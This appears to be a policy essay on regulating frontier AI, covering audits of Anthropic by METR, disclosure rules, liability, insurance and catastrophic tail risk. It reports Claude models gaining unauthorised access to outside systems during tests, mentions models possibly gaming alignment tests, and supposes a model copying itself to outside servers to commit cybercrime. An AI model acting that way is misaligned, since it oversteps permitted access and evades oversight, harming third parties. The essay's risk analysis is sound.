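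METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its conclusions to the public, but says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

Even small differences between the public and private versions can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in each about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. The public statement was accurate, but it left readers more certain than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two.

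A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the missing evidence in November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee is not a regulator, and Anthropic works separately with the British government's AI Security Institute. But legislators who have to decide whether to regulate AI research now have a serious finding they cannot check.

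Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because Anthropic gave METR access. Companies that publish less may be hiding more, or they may have done less work on the question.

### What nobody knows

A developer may not know how its model will behave either. Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

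This shared ignorance is not an information asymmetry, and disclosure can't remove it, because an auditor can't find a fact in a company's files that nobody has discovered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Officials can learn from that disclosure how much is unknown, which is useful, but they can't learn what the next model will do.

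The problem may be getting worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The remedies for ignorance that developers share with buyers and governments are research, cautious testing and, if the possible harm is great enough, restrictions imposed before the uncertainty is resolved. Each needs a justification other than information asymmetry.

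Sometimes the facts are in a company's records but nobody there has noticed them. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

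Anthropic also learned late of an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is, the company revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks because of the gap. If a rule had required developers to report only what they knew, both problems would have gone unreported until somebody looked. Disclosure rules therefore work better when they also specify what developers must check.

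### The market's own remedies

In the lemons example, the careful developer loses sales because customers can't recognise its model, so it has a reason to pay for proof. Suppose a trusted auditor charges $50 per customer. The careful developer can now sell for up to $1,000 and gain $150. The average developer gains $50 by also paying for an audit, since customers would otherwise mistake its model for the careless one. The careless developer doesn't buy an audit, and customers correctly conclude that its model is the careless one. All three models sell, and the total gain rises from $100 to $300 without any regulation.

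Certification of this kind has worked well for electrical goods. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Its engineers could test a lamp until it failed, and lamps of the same design were alike. Fires then showed whether the tests worked. Frontier AI has none of these advantages yet. A model changes often, behaves differently in different settings, and may never have shown the failure that matters most.

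Credit rating agencies show how outside assessment can fail. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, which most investors can't judge for themselves. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, which could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. From 1975, American regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, so issuers needed a good rating even if investors learned nothing from it. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Conflicts of interest were only partly to blame, because the agencies had also badly underestimated the effect of a nationwide fall in house prices.

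AI auditing could repeat this. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment, only free tokens for running AI models, so it does not have the rating agencies' main conflict of interest. But Anthropic chose its auditor and decided what the public could read. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff have such close social ties to AI companies that they would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR acknowledges the ties, but its reviews suggest that they have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, therefore seems stronger. Amodei has promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

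Ball proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among certifiers might produce better methods, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But developers might still seek certification for the legal protection and choose the most lenient certifier, much as bond issuers did with rating agencies.

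An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and three co-authors in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. The experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Frontier AI has too few qualified auditors for much random assignment, but a common fund and spot checks would be feasible.

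Large customers can also set conditions before they buy. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give NASA's Apollo programme as their example of procurement standards. How well such conditions work depends on how well the customer checks that they are met. The US Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet the department's requirements. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect anyone else.

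Insurers have money at stake, so they should want accurate information about risk. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that when premiums for commercial buildings rose, some owners installed new roofs to get better rates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that charged too little in order to win customers or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could make frontier AI safer, but only if the government requires coverage and designs the requirement carefully. Insurers also face a lemons problem, because they have to tell careful developers from careless ones before they can charge them different premiums.

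Reputation works where customers can eventually see what they bought. In an eBay experiment published in 2006, buyers paid about 8% more for the same postcards from an established seller than from new sellers. Reputation works much less well for hidden defects. Takata sold airbag inflators to the world's carmakers, who were expert buyers, and gave them false test data. Some of the inflators exploded years later.

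Developers can try to earn trust by making choices that cost them money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to a critic, in which he lists strict biological safeguards and support for a Californian safety law among Anthropic's costly choices. The list is some evidence of good intentions. But Amodei acknowledges that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each item, and a customer cannot learn from any of them whether a particular model is safe.

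### Which rules the justification supports

Since private remedies are weakest where the facts are hardest to check, there is a good case for making developers disclose some of them. Four kinds of rule fit the problem:

- Published safety frameworks, in which a developer states what it tests for and what results would make it hold a model back. Outsiders can then compare its conduct with its promises.
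- Incident reports. One company's accident is a warning to the others, but a company that keeps quiet avoids embarrassment.
- Independent audits, with a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw.
- Protection for whistleblowers, since employees often know what a report leaves out.

Whistleblowers are probably the cheapest way for governments to learn about problems inside a company. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to federal laboratory inspectors about its unreliable tests. The inspectors found serious failings at a company that had already convinced investors and a national pharmacy chain.

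Information asymmetry can sometimes justify a minimum standard as well. If officials banned the careless model in the lemons example, the other two would be worth $850 on average, enough to keep both in the market, and the total gain would be $300. But officials would first have to identify the careless model, and if they can, they can usually publish what they know and let customers decide. Publishing also preserves the $100 gain for customers content with a cheap model. A ban is better only where customers can't understand the information or the harm falls on other people.

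This justification does not support price control. A ceiling of $700 would keep the careful model off the market even if every customer recognised it. The justification also does not support limits on what models may be able to do, because a customer may understand that a model can write cyberattacks and want it for that reason. Disclosure may provide evidence for such a limit, but the reason for imposing it would be the harm the model could cause.

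### Objections to disclosure

Developers' strongest objection to disclosure is that it gives away trade secrets. Anthropic reasonably says that details of its research could help competitors, and if they helped everyone build more capable models faster, the public might not be safer. This is a reason to limit who sees the information, but some people could still see it. Drug companies give regulators unpublished trial and manufacturing data on the understanding that trade secrets stay confidential.

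Under a private arrangement with Anthropic, METR may state that the company has removed material from a report and whether METR's own conclusions depend on that material. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read passages missing from the public version and assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR 2026). But the developer still makes the final decision about what to remove. A law could give that decision to a regulator, or at least let a legislative committee read the full text in private.

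Another worry is that developers will produce documents that contain no useful information. Cotra says that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, so auditors have little to check. A long report can also make its most important page hard to find. Still, Anthropic's August report was informative. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several admissions in it, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and one of training directly on misaligned behaviour. Outside review also seems to improve such documents. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

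In other industries, disclosure tends to work better when it consists of short, specific facts that someone else has checked. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. An early study found that hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. A 2019 reanalysis attributed the fall in admissions to the end of a salmonella outbreak instead. Even a simple and popular disclosure rule may therefore do less than it appears to, so lawmakers should check whether it reduces harm as well as whether companies comply.

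In the United States, disclosure requirements also face a legal obstacle, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" to prevent deception. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2014 to uphold country-of-origin labels on meat.

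Courts are stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion. In 2024 another federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. That year the same court also blocked a requirement to assess in writing how online services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments would have been confidential, so confidentiality does not necessarily make such a requirement lawful.

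For AI, this distinction favours rules that require facts. The date an agent broke into another company's computers and a model's score on a named test are facts, but a claim that a model's catastrophic risk is "low" is a contested opinion. A court might still allow a law that requires such an opinion, because the two Californian laws concerned what people say online, while an AI risk report mostly concerns what a product can do. Until courts settle the question, lawmakers would be safer requiring test results and incident reports, which auditors can also check, than an overall verdict on risk.

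## Catastrophic tail risk

A catastrophic tail risk is a small or unknown chance of a harm that would bankrupt whoever caused it. The worst of these harms would also be irreversible. After an ordinary accident, by contrast, the company that caused it pays for the harm, and everybody learns how to avoid the next one. For frontier AI, the usual examples of catastrophic harm are an epidemic started with a model's help, a cyberattack that disables essential services across a continent, and AI agents that escape their developer's control.

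### When the company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages for a harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the company can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and spend too little on safety.

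Suppose an AI developer has $100 billion in assets, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that its model does $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is $100 million a year, or 5% of the expected harm. Global disasters can do more than $2 trillion of harm. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the Covid pandemic would cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

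A safeguard that halved this risk would be worth $1 billion a year to society. The most a developer would pay for it depends on its assets and on the liability rule:

| Developer's assets | Expected liability per year | Share of expected harm | Most it would pay under strict liability | Most it would pay under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | 0.05% | $0.5 million | $1 million |
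| $100 billion | $100 million | 5% | $50 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 50% | $500 million | $1 billion |

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so halving the risk halves its expected liability. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, installing it removes the company's liability entirely. Shavell shows that negligence can therefore produce proper care even from a company that could not pay for all the harm, like the one in the last row. But courts would have to know what proper care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI.

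Liability deters the richest developers more than you would expect from their balance sheets, because shareholders lose the whole value of the business in a bankruptcy, but it hardly deters start-ups.

Limited assets can also encourage care in one way, which Trout credits to the economist Randolph Beard. If a disaster would bankrupt a company, money it hadn't spent on care would go to its victims, so care effectively costs it less. But if the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the company saves on average only a tenth of a cent per dollar spent on care.

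Large companies do run out of money. Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 with an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. Some companies may even deliberately limit how much they could be made to pay. In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small firms had multiplied in American industries whose workers faced slow-acting hazards, which suggests that larger companies were moving dangerous work into firms with few assets.

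Executives might fear a disaster that could kill them too, even if no court could make them pay for it. But fear for their own lives protects others only so far. An executive who accepts a 0.1% chance of dying in such a disaster in return for a great fortune imposes the same chance on eight billion people, nearly all of whom get none of the fortune. And a developer that expects its competitors to take the risk anyway gains little safety by holding back.

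### Lawsuits compared with safety rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know more about their models than officials do and can choose the cheapest ones. This advantage is smaller where developers do not understand the danger either. Liability is also cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after somebody has been harmed, while a regulator has to examine models that would never have hurt anyone. With only a few developers at the frontier, however, the cost of examining their models is modest.

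The other two points favour safety rules. A developer could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and the victims might never find out whom to sue. Intelligence agencies still disagree about how the Covid pandemic began. The origin of an epidemic started with an AI model's help could be just as hard to trace, and identifying the model could be harder still. For everyday harms, such as a faulty answer that costs a customer money, the case for liability is much stronger on all four points.

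*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that combining safety rules with liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and companies can escape paying in full for the harm they cause. Even if a regulator makes the developer install the safeguard, $1 billion of expected harm a year remains, and the developer still bears only $50 million of it. It may therefore run a model that isn't worth the remaining risk. A tax on expected harm would make up the difference if officials could estimate the harm.

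Courts and regulators can both misjudge which precautions are worth taking. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model these errors and find that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when an activity's value to society exceeds the harm expected from careless firms. Their result supports protecting developers who follow the rules from some lawsuits. It is hard to apply to catastrophes because people disagree about how much harm to expect.

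### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Nobody knows whether the assumed 0.1% is right, and that uncertainty may itself increase the expected loss. The economist Martin Weitzman explained why in his work on climate change.

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, the probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes get worse. In a fat tail, it falls more slowly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two distributions for global warming that agree closely about the chance of more than 4.5°C:

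| Chance of warming above | 4.5°C | 6°C | 10°C | 20°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| Fat tail | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The fat-tailed and thinner-tailed distributions give almost the same probability of warming at 4.5°C, but at 20°C the fat-tailed probability is nearly 400 times as large. No data on ordinary warming could show which distribution is right.

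Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the less we know about the distribution of outcomes, the more probability we should give to extreme ones. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve. If we know its average and standard deviation, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we know the average but have to estimate the standard deviation from five observations, the chance of a result that far out by our estimate is about 1 in 490, because the true standard deviation may be much larger than the estimate. More observations make the tail of the distribution thinner, but with any finite number it stays fatter than the tail of a bell curve.

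The second part of his argument is about how much a loss matters. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to someone whose consumption is C, where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone who has lost half her consumption and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99%. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is fat enough, this value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is infinite. Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything they have to reduce the risk slightly.

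Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends, and linked it to a number, λ, for what civilisation is worth per person, in multiples of a year's consumption. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of that saved dollar grows without limit as λ does, however much data anyone has collected. With η at 2, his formulas imply that people should be willing to pay a share of their consumption equal to

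A = qλ / (1 + qλ)

to remove a probability q of the end of civilisation.

| Value of civilisation per person (λ) | Payment to remove a 0.1% chance | Payment to remove a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years' consumption | 9% | 33% |
| 1,000 years' consumption | 50% | 83% |
| 10,000 years' consumption | 91% | 98% |

The 83% figure is Weitzman's own example. The first row uses roughly the value economists put on an ordinary human life, and Weitzman thought the value of civilisation was presumably much higher. Nobody knows how much higher, and the answer depends heavily on it.

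### What the critics established

Pindyck objects that even near starvation, the value of an extra dollar is "very large", not infinite. Any ceiling on that value removes the infinite result, and under some ceilings the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, makes a similar point with an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions about welfare, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. He also shows that expected damage can be finite even when the tail is fat. If disasters ten times as large are a hundred times rarer, each tenfold increase in size adds a tenth as much expected damage as the one before, and the total is finite. If they are only five times rarer, each increase adds twice as much as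 the one before, and the total has no limit.

Nordhaus then looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail of the distribution was fat, but not fat enough for the theorem to apply unless people are far more averse to risk than they normally seem. This is weak evidence about the end of civilisation, because none of those collapses came close to it.

His most useful criticism for regulators is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect which policy to choose, however much they add to the expected loss. Advocates of AI regulation therefore have to show that a particular rule would reduce the risk.

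Money spent on averting an AI catastrophe is not available for averting others. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which people would pay 10% of national income to avoid if it were the only threat. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of national income, more than people have. Martin and Pindyck (2014) conclude in *Averting Catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when applied to such threats one at a time.

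In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics he used to express them. Replacing infinity with a ceiling makes the answer depend on the ceiling, which nobody knows how to set. I think both sides are right. A government can't use the theorem to decide how much to spend, but the theorem shows why it can't use an analysis that leaves out the extremes either.

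Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes, though he thought climate change was more worrying than any of the others. He compared them by how much evidence there is that the danger is limited. Astronomers have records of asteroid orbits and past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he argued that natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, so an engineered plant is unlikely to displace wild ones. Frontier AI has no comparable history or reassuring argument, but it also has nothing like the 22 published studies he used to estimate the climate risk.

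Much of the argument about tails may be unnecessary. Pindyck writes that if people face a "near-existential and not totally improbable threat" and can reduce it, they should act, whatever the shape of the distribution. Whether AI poses such a threat is an empirical question.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm is a reason to wait even when acting now looks worthwhile on average. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $40 billion in benefits but carry a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected gain is $40 billion minus $20 billion, or $20 billion, so immediate publication seems justified. Waiting a year for tests would reduce the benefits to $36 billion. The next table compares this with a model that the developer runs on its own servers and could withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Withdrawal would limit the harm to $10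 billion but forfeit the benefits.

| Choice | Expected gain if nobody can withdraw the model | Expected gain if the developer can |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $20.0 billion | $39.0 billion |
| Wait; tests find every dangerous model | $35.3 billion | $35.3 billion |
| Wait; tests find half of them | $25.6 billion | $35.2 billion |
| Wait; tests find none | $16.0 billion | $35.1 billion |

If the developer can withdraw the model, the delay does more harm than good. If nobody can withdraw it, waiting is better as long as the tests would find at least about a fifth of dangerous models. The value of waiting therefore comes from what people learn in the meantime, so a pause without research or testing only postpones the harm.

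Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because patients may die while a useful model is still being tested. Weitzman noted that emissions might turn out to be a hugely expensive and irreversible mistake, but that massive investments in clean energy might too. A new agency for AI could also be hard to undo, as radio licensing has been.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to keep liability effective. He argued that because courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, they should collect them earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running the larger risk. The developer would pay the victims ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

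In the example of the $100 billion developer, the developer doesn't pay for $1.9 billion of the expected harm each year. Suppose a smaller accident from the same weakness has a 10% chance of happening each year. If the court adds $19 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected cost rises by the missing $1.9 billion, and it can afford the award. The developer then has the right incentive to fix the weakness without waiting for an official to tell it how.

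American law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court also said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the accident did $200 million of damage, a ninefold award would be $1.8 billion, less than a tenth of the amount needed to create the incentive. Weil argues for changing the rules on punitive damages, and legislatures could make some of those changes.

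Even then, a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and very large awards would give developers a reason to hide their accidents. The proposal therefore depends on mandatory incident reporting. It also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can also make a developer pay for expected harm before it occurs. With full cover, the developer's annual premium would equal the expected harm for that year, and would fall if the developer became safer. The government has to require such cover because a judgment-proof company does not buy it voluntarily. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the company's victims.

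Compulsory insurance gives a company reason to be careful only if the insurer can see how careful it is. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, training them better does not reduce the premium. The company then has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, when its own $200 million would be at risk.

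The government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both asset and insurance requirements can exclude companies whose activity is worth the risk. A rule that AI developers must own enough to pay for a $2 trillion disaster would probably exclude all of them.

Trout's review of the evidence on insurance is moderately encouraging. He cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of the Texas oil industry, where an insurance requirement made it harder for producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers did much less environmental damage, and most of the production they lost moved to larger companies with better records. Trout concludes that insurers can do most to reduce large, rare accidents that harm outsiders. They have less to add on product safety, because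 customers already punish companies for unsafe products. Insurers can also pay for shared safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, which millions of separate drivers could not easily have organised.

Trout proposes an insurance requirement for frontier AI developers that covers only catastrophic accidents and encourages them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own together. He would not let a developer satisfy the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, because the risk would stay with the company.

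Insurance has two limits here that careful design cannot remove. It reduces accidents but does little about deliberate attacks, because terrorists don't buy insurance. Insurers can also go bankrupt. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion in capital, about a third of the $2 trillion loss. If the developer in the example bought $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets, it would face 10% of the expected harm instead of 5%. The insurer's inspections might provide a greater benefit than the cover itself.

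### Nuclear power as a precedent

The United States faced the same problem with nuclear reactors in the 1950s. Insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each plant, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought the private cover, the government promised another $500 million, and no one was liable for damages beyond that total.

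Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a shared fund. After a serious accident, every reactor owner has to contribute, up to a combined total of about $16 billion, so each operator has a stake in how the others behave. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up its own inspection body, and its mutual insurer considered the inspectors' ratings when setting premiums.

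The cap legally excused operators from paying damages above a set amount, but removing it might have changed little, because operators could still have been judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what they owed. Japanese law put no limit on nuclear operators' liability. The government later estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at about $190 billion. The plant's owner could not pay, and the state took control of the company.

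Both countries meant safety regulation to be the main protection against accidents, but it failed at Fukushima. The shared fund is the part most worth copying for frontier AI, because it gives competitors a reason to watch each other. A cap on liability would be bad policy without safety rules, because it removes an incentive to prevent accidents that those rules would have to replace.

### How good is the evidence?

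Biological weapons are the most studied danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of the other group, which was not a significant difference.

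The trial is good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into competent virologists by mid-2025, but much weaker evidence of safety now. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to detect a moderate effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

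Developers treat their newer models as more dangerous. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. A developer may treat a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule out the danger, so Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5 does not prove that anyone could make a weapon with the model.

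Estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction are opinions, and they differ widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly brought the two groups closer.

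Even the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which for eight billion people means an expected 390,000 deaths annually. But nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so this expected death toll is no more reliable than the guess it is based on.

Narrower questions are more useful for policy. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and security experts how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These are still guesses, but they concern a specific mechanism and suggest that these two measures would remove most of the added risk.

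The evidence about loss of control is thinner. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited, so its assessment gives little reassurance about more capable models.

### The case against precaution

If an unknown chance of disaster is enough to justify regulation, it can justify regulating anything. Some people feared that particle colliders would create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might consume the Earth, and nobody could prove that the probability was exactly zero. Precaution can also cause deaths. A 2022 study by Stephen Jarvis and two co-authors estimated that Germany's phase-out of nuclear power caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from increased air pollution by coal plants.

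Cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon, which gave physicists a good answer to the fear that strangelets created in a particle collider could destroy the planet. The argument for regulating frontier AI is better than a bare appeal to fear only if it passes tests that the strangelet argument failed. Its supporters should be able to describe how a model's measurable abilities would lead to the harm, look for evidence that limits the danger, and say in advance what results would make them relax the rule. The case about biological weapons passes these tests fairly well. The case about loss of control passes the first in outline, but researchers don't agree on what evidence would settle it.

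Delaying AI could forgo enormous benefits. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones calculates that, on one common assumption about welfare, very fast economic growth could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. The acceptable risk falls sharply if extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich, but rises again if AI would also save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would result in six million more deaths, the same expected number as a 0.075% chance of killing everyone alive today. Counting only people alive today, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Some measures might achieve this, but a delay during which nobody learns anything would not.

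This objection is strong against slowing all AI development but weaker against holding back one model that has failed a test, because doctors and scientists can keep using the previous model, which is usually only a few months older.

Regulation that makes AI safer could also concentrate control of it in too few hands. An agency that can stop any release decides who gets the most powerful technology, and a government could use that power to keep the best models for its own police and army. A dictatorship entrenched this way would itself be a catastrophe, and possibly an irreversible one. The history of the FCC suggests that officials will use whatever leverage a licence gives them. I don't think this problem has a complete solution. The safeguards that broadcast licensing lacked would reduce the danger, and the limits on releases should also apply to models the government uses.

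Finally, a national rule cannot stop people from downloading a foreign model. Because Chinese open-weight models follow the leaders so closely, an American order to hold back a dangerous ability might delay its spread by only three months. At $2 billion of expected harm a year, that delay would prevent about $500 million of harm, which could easily be less than it costs. The delay is worth more if people use it to prepare, for instance by repairing the software flaws that a new model can find. Protecting the leaders' models from theft and copying might also lengthen it. But if an ability is dangerous no matter who has it, lasting protection requires an agreement with China or defences that work whoever has the model.

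### Which instruments it supports

Testing before release is the easiest instrument to justify, because it costs little compared with the possible harm and produces information that the other instruments depend on. The tests should cover abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons, and apply only to models that go beyond what is already available. Some tests should take place before a developer uses the model internally. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers while still in testing and then commits cybercrimes, in which case a check at release would be too late.

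Security requirements are justified because once somebody has stolen a model's weights, no court or regulator can get every copy back. A developer also has too little reason to spend on security, since most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Security rules restrict what customers can do much less than a limit on releases would, so they are worthwhile even if the risk is at the low end of the estimates.

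Regulators should need more evidence to stop a release than to use milder powers, because stopping one can do more damage. Suppose 1% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag nine dangerous ones and about 50 safe ones, so roughly 85% of the alarms would be false. A failed test therefore justifies a short halt and further investigation. To impose a longer ban, the agency should have to show a court how the model could cause a catastrophe and why a restricted release would not be enough. Officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence when a developer plans to release open weights, because the weights cannot be recalled afterwards.

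This reasoning does not support requiring every AI company to hold a licence, or letting the state block models merely because they are unpopular, biased or bad for employment. Those problems may be serious, but people can compensate for them, correct them or vote on them afterwards.

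## What current AI laws and bills assume, and where they misfire

The laws in force mostly make developers disclose information. Several bills in the US Congress would let officials stop a model's release, and at least one would require approval for every advanced model.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their oversight as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

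California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. A violation costs up to $1 million.

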